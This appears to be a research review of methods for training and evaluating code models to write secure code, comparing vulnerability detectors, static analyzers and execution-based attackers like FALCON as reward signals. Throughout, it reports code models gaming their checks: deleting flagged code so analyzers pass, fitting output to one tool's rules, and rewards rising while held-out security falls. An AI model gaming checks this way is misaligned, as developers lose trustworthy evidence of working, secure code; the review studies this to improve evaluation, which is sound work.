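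The detector is a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 first wrote explanations for labeled examples, describing what the code does, then which weaknesses are plausible, and then whether each is present. The detector learned to reproduce these explanations and verdicts. GRPO training on another dataset, R2Vul, then rewarded it for each correct verdict. Because every training task comes with a CWE label, the detector has to check for only one named weakness.

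Wu's group tested these steps using the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged programs that are flawed) with recall (the share of flawed programs that are flagged). The original Qwen model scored 57.7. Fine-tuning on verdicts alone lowered the score to 53.8, whereas fine-tuning with explanations raised it to 62.6. The finished detector scored 67.9, slightly above GPT-4.1's 66.3. Without the CWE label, the detector scored 64.0.

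SecCoderX uses no unit tests in training. Instead, it compares each new program with the one that the untrained model wrote for the same task:

- The security term v is 2 if the detector passes the program and 0 otherwise.
- The length term l is 1 if the program is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer in lines of code, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 outside these limits.
- The structure term s runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar the two programs' syntax trees are, ignoring the names of variables.
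- The format term is 1 if the answer is properly marked as code.

The total reward is

format + v + l + v · l · (1 + s)

A program that passes the detector earns 8 if its length is normal and its structure is unchanged, and a flagged program of normal length earns 2. An empty program also passes but earns −3, so deleting everything earns less than leaving the flaw in. But a genuine repair that makes a short program more than 50% longer also earns less than the flawed original, between −3 and −7.

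Wu's group tested the trained models on CyberSecEval and CWEval, neither of which had supplied the training signal. Their main measure is a program's functional score, set to 0 if the program is insecure. Averaged over the two benchmarks, this score rose from 32.5% to 35.8% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen coder, from 28.4% to 31.9% for the 3-billion-parameter version, and from 20.0% to 21.9% for CodeLlama-7B.

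Most of the larger Qwen model's gain came from CyberSecEval, where another language model judged whether the code worked. On CWEval, which runs the code, the score rose only from 32.9% to 34.3%. The number of secure programs went from 40 to 46 out of 119, but the average functional score fell by four points. CodeLlama's CWEval score dropped slightly. The evidence for real improvement is better than in REAL because it comes from external benchmarks, but the improvement is small.

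The reward ablations suggest that the detector helps modestly. Removing the security term lowered the average functional-and-secure score by 2.6 points, so the detector accounts for most of the 3.4-point gain. Removing the length term lowered the score by 2.3 points. Surprisingly, this hurt security and not function, perhaps because the length limit steers the model toward small repairs to its original program. Removing the structure term made programs slightly safer but reduced how often they worked by 5.6 points, and the combined score rose by 0.5 points. Removing the format term raised it by 0.6 points. The full reward therefore did not score highest on the paper's main measure, although differences this small could be chance.

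### How such a noisy detector can help

Across four benchmarks, SecCoderX's detector averaged 59% precision and 81% recall. It missed about 19% of flawed programs, close to the rate for the hypothetical attacker discussed earlier, but raised far more false alarms. If half the test programs were flawed, it must have flagged more than half of the safe ones. Filtering a pool in which 40% of programs are flawed with this detector would lower the flawed share to a little under 25%, compared with 13% for the hypothetical attacker.

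In the terms used by Rad and colleagues, a safe program's chance of passing is still 20 to 25 percentage points higher than a flawed one's. If the errors are random, training should therefore move in the right direction, but slowly. GRPO also makes some systematic errors harmless. For example, if the detector flags everything that handles passwords, all the programs for a password task get the same verdict, so none is favored. Errors can mislead the trainee only if they favor one way of solving a task over another.

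PrimeVul, a dataset of real vulnerable functions and their patched versions, shows how serious such errors might be. Patches can be very small, so the two versions may look almost the same. SecCoderX's detector reached 81% recall on PrimeVul but only 50% precision, even though some of its training examples came from PrimeVul. If the test contained equal numbers of flawed and patched functions, the detector flagged about 81% of the flawed ones and 80% of the patched ones, so it could barely distinguish between them. Larger models did little better. GPT-4.1 reached 55% precision, and no model in the comparison did noticeably better than that.

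Detectors do best on the kind of data they were trained on. SecCoderX's detector reached 73% precision on the R2Vul dataset. An earlier detector built for that dataset reached 74% there, but 50% to 52% on the other three benchmarks.

A detector that fails on PrimeVul could still be useful in training because the trainee's attempts at one task often differ more than a function and its patch do. For example, one program may paste user input into a query while another uses parameters, a difference much easier to recognize than a corrected boundary check. But the trainee should stop making the obvious mistakes first. Its remaining attempts would then look more like PrimeVul's pairs, and the detector's verdicts would become less informative. This is a conjecture, because none of these experiments measured the detector's accuracy on the trainee's own code as training progressed.

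### Rewards for individual tokens

Quan and colleagues designed SRCode to show a model in training which parts of a program made it safe. They took flawed C and C++ code from PrimeVul, had DeepSeek-R1 repair it, checked the repairs with CodeQL, and inspected a sample by hand. They first trained the model to detect and repair flaws in this data.

During reinforcement learning, the 480-billion-parameter teacher model Qwen3-Coder read each new program and identified the tokens that implemented a security measure, such as a boundary check. Each of these tokens received a bonus of 0.2. If the teacher found a vulnerability, it spread a penalty evenly over the whole program, because flaws are often missing code, which has no tokens to penalize. An ordinary reward model also scored the programs.

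The 7-billion-parameter Qwen coder's functional-and-secure rate rose from 28.9% to 38.5% on CWEval's C and C++ tasks, a gain of about five tasks. It also rose from 45.0% to 54.2% on the Python tasks, although the security data was in C and C++. CWEval was independent of the training signal. The model's CodeLMSec score rose from 75.9% to 88.7%, but CodeQL, which grades that benchmark, had also checked the training data.

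The improvement seems to have come from the token rewards. Fine-tuning alone brought the C and C++ score to 32.7%, and adding reinforcement learning without token rewards lowered it to 30.8%. In one task, the program had to return −1 for an invalid array index. The model trained without token rewards checked the index but shut down the whole program if it was invalid, which an attacker could use to take a service offline. The model trained with token rewards returned −1 as instructed.

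It is less clear how much of the gain came from the security signal. The teacher was almost 70 times the size of the trainee and marked good code token by token, so it may have passed on some general programming skill too. The trainee's score rose from 65.9% to 69.5% on one ordinary coding benchmark but stayed the same on another.

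## Training against attackers that run the code

Rewording a check may stop an attacker that only reads code from reporting a flaw, but it won't stop one that runs the code. However, an attacker that runs code needs hostile inputs that reach the flaw and a way to recognize a security failure. There is often no single correct response to an attack, since one secure program may reject a hostile file path with an error while another returns nothing.

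In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) introduce FALCON, a system that treats finding an input that causes a failure and recognizing that failure as separate tasks. They compared it with other attackers, first as a source of feedback for repairing programs and then as a source of training reward, and graded the results with tests that none of the attackers had seen.

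### How FALCON finds and confirms a flaw

A language model can act as an attacker in two simple ways. It can read the code and judge whether it is secure, which requires predicting what the program would do on untried inputs. It can also write security tests, but it must state the correct result of each test in advance, and if it guesses wrong, safe code fails or flawed code passes.

FALCON gives the attacker model less to do, leaving the verdict to a separate verifier. The attacker receives the task and the code and writes short scripts, called probes, usually five to ten for each function under attack. Each probe calls the function with a hostile input or in a hostile environment. FALCON instructs the attacker not to state an expected result or a verdict. It runs each probe in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the probe can do no harm, and records a trace of the input, the return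 value, any errors, the side effects and which function was running at each point. The verifier then judges the trace.

If a function should only read files in one folder, a probe can test this by planting a file with a unique marker outside that folder and requesting it through a hostile path. If the function's output contains the marker, the function has read a file it should not have. This check doesn't require predicting the function's exact output.

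The verifier first checks for crashes caused by memory errors. It then applies 21 hand-written detectors, which Le and colleagues based on 33 CWE entries without consulting any benchmark's tests. A language model judges any unresolved traces, given the task description but not the code.

Probes can also create false evidence. A badly written probe might replace the function it should attack with its own version, or open the forbidden file itself and print the contents. The trace would then show a leak even if the code under test were safe. FALCON therefore checks each probe before running it, and afterwards checks that the function under attack ran and produced the suspicious event. In one set of experiments, these checks rejected 11.4% of 24,515 probes, mostly at the second check. Some of these probes could otherwise have sent safe programs back for repair.

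Language models can write sound exploits, at least for a given set of tasks. Von Arx and colleagues audited 71 automatically written exploits by hand and found only one unsound. But they found that exploits meant to exhaust memory or computing time were often spurious, because the tasks didn't specify how much data the program had to handle. One of FALCON's detectors looks for this kind of failure.

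To test the verifier separately from the attacker, Le and colleagues gave it CWEval's own test inputs, whose correct verdicts are known. The crash check and the detectors were right 97.5% of the time. They missed 2.6% of the violations and flagged 2.3% of the safe runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was right 88% of the time when given traces but only 61% when given source code. CodeQL was right 57% of the time and missed two thirds of the flaws.

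However, someone had already found the inputs in that test. When FALCON has to find them itself, the result depends heavily on the attacker model and how many probes it writes. Against programs it had written itself, GPT-5.4 provoked at least one apparent violation on 20% of CWEval's tasks with a single probe, 36% with five to ten and 40% with ten to twenty. As the attacker, the smaller open model GPT-OSS-20B leveled off at 17%. Naming the right type of weakness didn't improve GPT-5.4's results, and naming a wrong one made them worse. So an attacker can still miss many vulnerabilities even if its verifier rarely errs.

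### Repairing code with four kinds of feedback

The first comparison tested four attackers without changing any model's weights. GPT-5.4-mini wrote solutions to CWEval's 119 tasks and revised them over five rounds, using feedback from one of the four. Each attacker also reported how many programs it considered secure. CWEval's functional and security tests, hidden from all four attackers, provided the held-out evaluation.

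| Source of feedback | Change in the share it passed | Change in the functional-and-secure rate |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 points | +25.2 points |
| CodeQL | +5.0 points | +6.7 points |
| Language model reading the source code | +16.0 points | 0 |
| Attacker-written tests with expected results | +11.8 points | −1.7 points |

All four attackers' results showed progress, but the last two brought no overall improvement. FALCON raised the functional-and-secure rate from 61.3% to 86.6%, a gain of 30 tasks. CodeQL's feedback led to a gain of eight tasks, and the attacker-written tests led to a loss of two. CodeQL's results did not overstate the progress, but it helped little because of its high miss rate.

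Feedback from the language model that read source code produced a net gain of zero, but its effect varied widely between programming languages. It gained six tasks in Python, where the final rate of 88% was close to FALCON's 92%, but lost four in C++ and two in Go. The attacker-written tests helped in C and hurt in Go and Python. A signal can therefore help with some code and hurt with other code, and its own clean rate does not show which. FALCON's feedback gained at least four tasks in every language.

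FALCON's advantage may come partly from better explanations and partly from more accurate verdicts. It gives the coding model the input that broke the program and a record of what happened, which should make the flaw easier to fix. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects. CWEval is also closer to FALCON than to the other attackers, since CWEval and FALCON both run the code and look for the consequences of known weakness types. They use different inputs, but both would miss a flaw that neither is designed to notice.

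FALCON improved GPT-5.4 and its two smaller versions by 24 to 25 points on CWEval and by 22.5 to 24 points on SecCodeBench-V2, a set of 98 tasks mostly derived from real vulnerabilities. Most of the improvement came in the first two rounds. The smallest model's functional-and-secure rate on CWEval rose from 52.9% to 77.3%.

### SecCodePRM, REAL and FALCON as rewards

The coding model can read about the attack during repair, but in reinforcement learning it receives only a score. For this second comparison, Le and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 655 tasks from SecCodePLT+, and tested them on another 164. Half the reward was the share of unit tests passed. The other half was a score from FALCON, REAL's static analyzer, or a learned detector called SecCodePRM, or the average of two of these. They graded solutions to the held-out tasks with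 the benchmark's own functional and safety tests.

In *SecCodePRM*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026) describe a process reward model of the same name, which scores an answer step by step instead of only at the end. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coder on flawed programs and their repaired versions, and labeled a block of code vulnerable if the repair had changed it. Each block's score is the model's estimated probability that the block is safe minus its estimated probability that the block is vulnerable. The worst blocks count most toward the program's overall score.

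SecCodePRM was right 97% of the time on pairs of flawed and repaired functions from PrimeVul, although SecCoderX's detector could barely tell such pairs apart. On SVEN, a smaller dataset with human-checked labels, SecCodePRM was right only 72% of the time. This large difference makes its accuracy on a trainee's code hard to predict.

Yu and colleagues tested SecCodePRM as a filter but only proposed using it as a reward. Using it to choose among 20 candidates per task raised the share of CWEval programs that were both functional and secure by 13%. But the share that worked, whether secure or not, rose by 11%, and a general-purpose process reward model also beat the baseline by a wide margin. Much of the gain may therefore have come from choosing better programs in general rather than from recognizing security flaws.

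In Le and colleagues' experiment, SecCodePRM did worst of all as a reward. The table shows functional-and-secure rates on the held-out tasks.

| Security half of the reward | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| REAL | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| REAL and SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and REAL | 57.3% | 70.9% |
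| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |

Every model's training reward rose. With the smaller model, however, the rewards from REAL and SecCodePRM kept rising after the held-out rate began to fall. This shows that a security reward for code can be over-optimized in the way Gao and colleagues measured with language models.

Averaging REAL with SecCodePRM did not help, perhaps because two attackers that only read code miss many of the same flaws. Adding either one to FALCON helped by 2 to 9 points. REAL helped more with the smaller model, and SecCodePRM helped more with the larger one. Le and colleagues trained each version only three times, so that reversal may be chance, but FALCON's lead over both alternatives is large at both model sizes.

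The comparison has no version trained on unit tests alone. Without one, it is hard to say how much FALCON improved the security of the models' code and how much the other two rewards held it back. If the attacker rarely flagged anything, nearly all the training signal would come from the unit tests. In REAL's original experiments, training on unit tests alone produced mostly flawed code, so FALCON probably contributed a good deal, although REAL's own analyzer graded those results.

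The models trained with FALCON also stayed closer to their starting points than the others did, though training penalized movement only weakly. Over-optimization usually worsens with distance from the starting point, so stopping the REAL and SecCodePRM runs earlier would have avoided some of the decline in the smaller model, but it might not have closed the gap.

### The cost of rewarding code when evidence is missing

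For repair, FALCON distinguishes a program that survived its probes from one that no valid probe reached, but its reward treats the two the same. A program loses the security half of the reward only if the crash check or one of the 21 detectors finds a violation. If the traces are inconclusive or every probe fails, the program gets full credit for security.

Le and colleagues chose this rule because a false alarm would repeatedly penalize correct code and push the trainee toward overly defensive programs that do less of what the user wants. The rule also excludes the language model that judges difficult traces, so every penalty is based on a recorded event. It therefore misses more flaws, because it doesn't penalize those that the probes fail to reach or that only the language model would have recognized.

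The probes in this experiment were probably weaker than those used for repair. Qwen3-8B wrote them, and it is smaller than GPT-OSS-20B, which had leveled off early in the previous test of attackers. It wrote them only once, after reading the starting model's solutions, and they were reused for 50 passes through the training tasks to save computing time. They may have become less suited to the trainee's code as it changed. For example, a probe that plants a hostile file has no effect if the new program reads the data from somewhere else, so the program gets full security credit even if the flaw is still there.

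These gaps may explain why adding a second attacker helped. When no probe reaches a group of programs, FALCON gives them all the same security score, while REAL or SecCodePRM can still score some of them differently. REAL's analyzer errs toward false alarms, which partly offsets FALCON's leniency. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but an experiment could use the second attacker to score only the programs for which FALCON had no evidence.

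Lenient checkers have caused problems in other settings. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and Gangadharan (2026) trained models to explain decisions about who may access what, a task for which they could compute the explanations' true faithfulness exactly. Under a lenient checker, the models padded their answers. The checker's score ended at 0.940, while true faithfulness fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

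With code and unit tests, the harm can be much smaller. Zhang's models trained on tests with natural gaps did almost as well overall as models trained on stricter tests. But they improved less on new tasks where the original tests had such gaps, so an average over all tasks can understate the harm. A security reward could have the same problem if its gaps are concentrated in particular types of flaw.

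### Training a test writer alongside the code model

Developers can train the attacker along with the code model instead of reusing old probes. *Code-A1*, by Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), applies this idea to ordinary programming errors. One model writes solutions, and another reads them and writes tests to make them fail. Both start from the same Qwen2.5-Coder model but have separate weights and opposite training objectives. A single model doing both jobs could earn rewards by writing trivial tests for its own code.

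The test writer must not earn rewards for impossible or incorrect tests. Wang and colleagues therefore run every test against a known correct solution, discard the calls that fail, and correct any wrong expected answers. Half of the test writer's reward is the share of its tests that were valid as written. The other half is

(P_old − P_new + 1) / 2

where P_old is the share of stored tests from earlier rounds that the program passes, and P_new is the share of new tests that it passes. If a program passes 90% of the old tests but only 50% of the new ones, this half of the reward is 0.7. If it passes 50% of the old tests and all the new ones, the value is 0.25. The test writer therefore has to keep finding errors that its earlier tests did not expose.

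The stored tests also protect the code model's earlier progress. A replay store keeps tests the model has failed until it passes them. Without the store, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on three programming benchmarks fell from 56.95% to 55.78%. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to forgetting. Once an adapting attacker moves on to new errors, the code model can repeat old ones without penalty.

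Compared with human-written tests, the method raised the average score from 56.2% to 57.0% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 65.1% to 66.2% for the one with 3 billion, and from 70.4% to 70.7% for the one with 7 billion. These gains are small, but the method worked without human-written tests. It still needed a correct solution for every task.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the attacker had to keep adapting by training new 1.5-billion-parameter code models on fixed sets of tests. The average score was 55.40% with tests from the untrained test writer and 56.75% with tests from the trained one. Training the code model and test writer together gave 56.95%. In this experiment, most of the benefit came from having a better attacker rather than one that changed during training.

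Giving the test writer the code it was testing had a larger effect. Giving it only the task description lowered the average score to 55.00%, below the score with human-written tests. FALCON's reward falls between these two cases, because its attacker was given the starting model's programs but none of the later ones. Writing new probes for the trainee's current code might therefore improve the reward considerably.

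Code-A1's method would be harder to use for security. A correct solution is enough to check a functional test because it gives the expected answer to any valid input. But two secure programs can respond differently to the same attack, so comparing programs with a single reference solution would sometimes flag safe behavior. FALCON's detectors avoid this by looking for the harm itself, such as a leaked marker, but someone has to define each kind of harm first.

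### Training a security reviewer against an adapting opponent

*Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes security training with an attacker that adapts, but it aims to improve a model that reviews code rather than one that writes it. One group of models edits real applications, adding either a flaw of a known type or a harmless change. Another group reviews the edits and tries to identify the flawed ones. A flawed edit earns a reward only if the program builds, passes its tests and a real exploit works against it.

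Requiring a working exploit keeps a static analyzer's mistakes out of the reward. In a sample of 600 edits, an analyzer flagged 18.3% of those that no exploit could trigger and missed 4.6% of those with a working exploit. If the analyzer had decided the reward, models could have earned credit for flaws that did not exist.

The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed edits caught and the share of safe edits passed. Guessing gives 50%. On four applications not used in training, the reviewer scored 59.3% after supervised training alone. Further training against a frozen opponent raised this to 60.8%, and training against an adapting group of opponents raised it to 64.8%. The reviewer trained against the adapting group scored 87.0% on held-out examples from the application used for training, which means much of what it had learned did not carry over to other software.

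The difference between 60.8% and 64.8% suggests that adaptation helps, but variety among opponents seems to matter too. One reviewer trained with one adapting opponent scored only 61.4%, close to the 60.8% with a frozen opponent. The full method keeps four models on each side and regularly replaces the weakest. Without replacement and the measures that keep the models different from one another, accuracy fell to 63.6%.

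Pahwa and colleagues attribute the weak result with a frozen opponent to overfitting, in which the reviewer learns to recognize that opponent's patterns while its accuracy on other code stalls. Its training reward can still keep rising, because the reward increases whether the reviewer is getting better at security or only at beating this opponent. The team therefore also tested reviewers against an outside attacker and against opponents from earlier in training. A code model trained against a frozen attacker needs the same kind of check.

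These results seem to conflict with Code-A1, where a fixed set of tests worked almost as well as an adapting attacker. However, those tests came from the finished test writer, while the frozen opponent in *Peer Pressure* was the initial model. Both results would make sense if the attacker's strength matters more than whether it keeps changing. Training a new reviewer against frozen copies of the final opponents would help test this explanation.

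A reviewer trained this way could in principle supply the reward for a code model, but its false alarms would penalize safe code. At settings where it catches 84% of flawed edits and flags 10% of safe ones, only 31% of its alarms would be correct if 5% of edits were flawed, and only 8% if 1% were flawed. As the code model improved and its flaws became rarer, a growing share of the penalties would fall on safe code. These figures come from the application used for training, where the reviewer performed best.

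Computing time also helps explain why researchers freeze their attackers. One training run for the smaller reviewer took about eight hours on a machine with four GPUs. Generating edits, reviewing them and updating the models took less than two of those hours. Running and attacking the applications took most of the rest, even though the system worked on eight containers at a time.

### Flaws outside the attacker's list

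Running the code gives strong evidence only of flaws that the attacker can recognize. FALCON's reward depends on its crash check and 21 detectors. Each exploit program in *Peer Pressure* confirms one type of flaw, chosen before training, and Pahwa and colleagues note that neither the reward nor the test covers flaws that depend on the program's state, take several steps or build up over several edits. A high score does not show whether training made such flaws more common, less common or neither.

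*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark that shows how much can fall outside such lists. Its 186 Python tasks cover nearly 80 CWE types. Each task comes from a real project in which a programmer wrote a feature with a security flaw that someone later fixed. Zhao and colleagues removed the feature and had a language model write a request for it that didn't mention security. Tests added with the original fix check whether the new version has the same flaw. The team reviewed these tests by hand so that they would accept other secure solutions.

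In the original evaluation, the best combination of model and coding tool produced working code for 57.0% of the tasks, but code that was also secure for only 11.8%. When the model was told exactly which type of weakness to avoid, it produced working code for 55.4% of the tasks and code that was also secure for only 15.1%. When it had to identify the risks itself, the figures were 50.0% and 14.5%.

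FALCON's reward cannot detect timing flaws, such as one in the Django web framework. Django's secure function for checking passwords does dummy work when an account has no usable password, so that the response takes about as long as usual. The model's version returned at once, so an attacker could measure the difference and work out which usernames exist. None of FALCON's detectors measures timing, and its instructions forbid probes that depend on the clock. A program with this flaw would therefore receive full security credit in training.

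Le and colleagues tested FALCON's repair feedback on SusVibes, using four models and three coding tools. The feedback raised the share of solutions that were both functional and secure by 3 to 5 points on average, compared with about 25 points on CWEval. For GPT-5.4, that share rose from 20.3% to 25.3%, and the share of solutions that worked rose from 68.8% to 71.0%. Unlike the security prompts that Zhao and colleagues tried, FALCON did not reduce the average share of working solutions for any of the four models. But almost two thirds of GPT-5.4's working solutions still failed the security criteria.

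The missing types of flaw are only one possible reason for the smaller gain. The projects in SusVibes contain more than 200,000 lines of code on average, and a flaw may depend on parts that a probe never sets up correctly. FALCON also attacks only the functions that the model has changed. The repair system used a language model to judge difficult traces, so it was less limited by the list of detectors than the reward is.

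### Small models and limited training

The code models in these reinforcement learning experiments had at most 7 billion parameters, and the largest reviewer had 9 billion. Le and colleagues compared two sizes of trained model, and the smaller showed the clearest over-optimization. Two sizes are too few to show whether larger models are safer to train this way. Larger models may find a genuine repair more easily, but they may also find more ways to pass a fixed set of probes. The repair experiments used much stronger models, but gave them at most five rounds of feedback and did not change their weights.

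The training runs were also fairly short. Code-A1 trained for 111 steps, *Peer Pressure* for 1,000 rounds, and Le and colleagues' models for roughly 500 batches of 64 tasks. In a longer run, FALCON's fixed probes could become less useful as the trainee's programs grow less like the ones Qwen3-8B wrote the probes for. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the trainee might specialize against the probes and propose writing new ones periodically during training.

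## What a second examiner finds in code that passed the first

In FALCON's held-out comparison, some attackers measured steady progress while the code got no better. Many earlier methods for secure code generation were not tested this way, and their developers usually measured security with CodeQL alone. Several groups have since checked the resulting code with a second examiner. Researchers in automated program repair have studied the same problem for longer, because a repair tool succeeds by making one known failure disappear.

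### Three analyzers on the same code

*A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) re-examined four methods. SVEN, which shares its name with the dataset mentioned earlier, uses labeled examples of flawed and sound code to train a "secure" prefix, a set of numbers placed before the prompt to steer the model. SafeCoder fine-tunes the model itself on similar examples. CodeGuard+ steers the model's choice of each token and adds security hints to the prompt, without any training.

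Only PromSec works against an attacker. Bandit scans a program, a second neural network alters the code to remove the weaknesses, and the language model turns the altered code into a new prompt for the next attempt. The loop ends when Bandit finds no weaknesses. Like training with a reward, this process selects for code that passes one tool's checks.

The tests covered five open models and, for PromSec, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. All the tasks were in Python, with 1,140 from the benchmark BigCodeBench and 1,201 from an extended version of SecCodePLT. Dai and colleagues ran unit tests and three static analyzers (CodeQL, Bandit and Bearer) on the same programs.

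CodeQL passed almost everything, including code from models without any security treatment. For most models, Bearer and Bandit gave clean rates about 25 percentage points lower. After SafeCoder's fine-tuning, for example, Qwen2.5-Coder's code on BigCodeBench was 99% clean according to CodeQL, 75% according to Bandit and 65% according to Bearer. Dai and colleagues reproduced the developers' reported CodeQL results on the methods' original test tasks. On the new tasks, CodeQL found so few problems in the untreated models' code that it could hardly show an improvement.

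A lower clean rate can come from better detection or from more false alarms. To find out which, the team randomly sampled 44 programs generated by Mistral with SVEN and checked them by hand. The published counts add up to only 42 programs, 21 flawed and 21 safe. The last two examiners in the table are general-purpose language models.

| Examiner | Flawed programs caught (of 21) | Safe programs flagged (of 21) |
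|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 21 | 21 |

CodeQL raised no false alarms but missed 19 of the 21 flaws. The two language models, Qwen and Llama, caught nearly every flaw by flagging nearly every program. Rad and colleagues' J, the pass rate of safe programs minus that of flawed ones, was 14 percentage points for Bearer, 10 for both CodeQL and Qwen, 5 for Bandit and zero for Llama. With so few programs, the ranking may be due to chance, but none of the five looks like a strong training signal for this code.

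The labels are open to dispute. Dai and colleagues present one program as having a flaw that CodeQL missed. The task was to run a backup script, and the program ran it without checking for malicious commands. Whether that is a flaw depends on who can supply the script, which the one-line task description doesn't specify.

PromSec allows a more direct test for evasion, because its loop uses Bandit but not Bearer. On the SecCodePLT tasks, PromSec raised Bandit's clean rate and lowered Bearer's for two models, DeepSeek-Coder and Mistral, as one would expect if the loop had fitted the code to Bandit's rules. With GPT-3.5 on BigCodeBench, however, both rates rose by about nine points, so a check with a second static analyzer would have confirmed the improvement. But the share of programs that passed all their unit tests fell from 51% to 32%.

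### Clean code that no longer works

PromSec lowered the share of GPT-3.5's BigCodeBench programs that passed every unit test and all three analyzers from 32% to 24%. Most other combinations of method and model also did worse than the model alone. CodeGuard+ improved the results for CodeLlama and Mistral, but it had an advantage, because Dai and colleagues chose its security hints based on the weaknesses the analyzers had already found in each model's code. The SecCodePLT results are less informative because a language model wrote the unit tests, and even GPT-4o passed all of them on only 9% of the tasks.

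The team inspected programs by DeepSeek-Coder to see how code could become clean but stop working. The untreated model had written 146 working BigCodeBench programs that the analyzers flagged as flawed. The table shows how many of these became clean but broken under each method, and two of the causes.

| Method | Source of the security signal | Became clean but broken | Code removed | Flaw still there, but missed |
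|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | Labeled examples | 69 | 75% | 3% |
| SafeCoder | Labeled examples | 20 | 60% | 25% |
| CodeGuard+ | Constraints during writing | 31 | 68% | 3% |
| PromSec | Repeated Bandit scans | 63 | 92% | 0% |

In most cases the risky code had disappeared. One program was supposed to create files of random numbers, but under CodeGuard+ only the imports and the function's opening line remained. Most of the other cases were incomplete programs, repeated nonsense words or code for a different task.

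For SVEN and SafeCoder, the missing code more likely reflects damage from training than learned evasion of an attacker, because both methods learn from labeled examples and never receive an analyzer's verdict on the model's own output. Even among DeepSeek-Coder's programs that already worked and were clean, and so had nothing to remove, 28% stopped working under SafeCoder, 40% under CodeGuard+, 59% under SVEN and 70% under PromSec. These failures fit Peng and colleagues' suspicion that SafeCoder teaches a model to avoid security-sensitive code, but they also fit a general loss of ability.

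A simpler explanation for PromSec is that deleting the flagged code clears Bandit's warnings and ends the loop. But the inspection covered only programs that had stopped working, so it would have missed any working program that kept a flaw the analyzers no longer detected. The 0% in the last column is therefore not evidence that PromSec avoids evasion.

### Reworded prompts and a joint test

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) tested whether SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec still worked when the prompt changed. On SVEN's own test tasks, CodeQL passed 93.7% of the code from a 2.7-billion-parameter model. Rewriting the comments as a beginner's informal questions lowered that rate by 9 points, and reversing their advice, so that "validate inputs" became "disable input validation", lowered it by 13. The same changes lowered SafeCoder's rate by 3 and 8 points.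 The informal questions are the fairer test, because a model that disables a check on request is only following the prompt.

PromSec's clean rate rose under every change, from 88% to between 90% and 98%, and reached 95% even with the reversed advice. Tessa and colleagues suggest that harder inputs led to more rounds of repair. Since Bandit both guided those rounds and graded the result, extra rounds could raise the score whether or not the code got safer.

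They then ran all three methods on CodeSecEval, a Python benchmark whose tests check both function and security. The percentages include tasks on which a method produced no code.

| Method | Clean according to CodeQL | Passed function and security tests | Did not work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 5.8% | 46.0% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 3.0% | 37.0% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 13.3% | 60.0% |

With the informal questions or the reversed advice, PromSec's clean rate rose further, to over 99%. Meanwhile, the share of programs that passed the tests fell from 13% to between 3% and 5%, and the share that did not work rose to between 71% and 76%. CodeQL was a held-out examiner here because PromSec's loop doesn't use it, yet its results still improved slightly. A held-out examiner that doesn't run the code can entirely miss such a loss of working programs.

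The joint test doesn't show how much harm the methods did, because it has no results for the untreated models. SVEN's models were already weak before SVEN was applied. The 2.7-billion-parameter model solved 14.0% of the tasks in an ordinary coding benchmark on the first attempt without SVEN, and 11.7% with the secure prefix. Some of PromSec's failures were easy to correct. In one, it wrote sound code for generating a strong encryption key, but as a script instead of the requested function, so the tests had nothing to call.

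Tessa and colleagues also report a "consensus" score, which requires the analyzers, a language model and the tests to all agree. It is higher than the test score alone, which should be impossible under that definition, so the test scores are safer to use.

### Alerts that reach the model as it writes

A model that is told exactly what an analyzer flagged may fix the flaw or only remove the alert. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, measured how often each happened. In their main method, Steering, the static analyzer Semgrep scans the program after every new line. When it raises an alert, the system deletes the code from the flagged line onward, adds the alert and a recommended fix to the prompt, and has the model continue. The model's weights don't change. The study also covers a version that puts the alert in a code comment,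 and FDSP, an earlier method that revises finished programs until the analyzer finds nothing.

The clearest comparison uses RiskyPy, a set of 73 Python tasks whose solutions tend to trigger alerts. Lunghi and colleagues tested Steering, the comment version and two versions of FDSP on three models. The share of programs that worked and had no alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, by 12 to 48 percentage points. When a separate language model judged security instead, the share that worked and were judged secure rose significantly in only two comparisons, both with the strongest model, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. It fell in seven of the other ten, so the small number of tasks can't be the only reason the two sets of results differ. The judge was also fallible. It agreed with each of two human experts about 73% of the time, although the experts agreed with each other only 66% of the time.

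False alarms explain much of the gap. Without steering, only 10% of DeepSeek's programs worked and triggered no alerts, but the judge found that 52.5% worked and were secure. Steering raised the alert-free share by 47 points but the secure share by only 12, so much of the apparent progress came from rewriting code that was already secure. An attacker's clean rate can therefore overstate an improvement even if no vulnerability has evaded the attacker. The analyzer may not have been essential, because asking DeepSeek to criticize and revise its own programs raised the secure share by 11 points.

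Lunghi and colleagues also compared alerts with working exploits, using 84 Python tasks from BaxBench. Among DeepSeek's working applications, the analyzers flagged 32% of those that an exploit could break and about 36% of the rest, so the alerts did not help identify the exploitable applications. On a third benchmark, which has security tests, the analyzers flagged at most 6% of the programs that worked but were insecure.

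Semgrep's most frequent alert on BaxBench flagged a setting the task required, which let the server accept connections from outside its container. The models had instructions to put the task first, but they removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's applications that were successfully exploited fell from 32% to 22%, but the share that worked fell from 66% to 48%, and the functional-and-secure rate fell from 39% to 29%.

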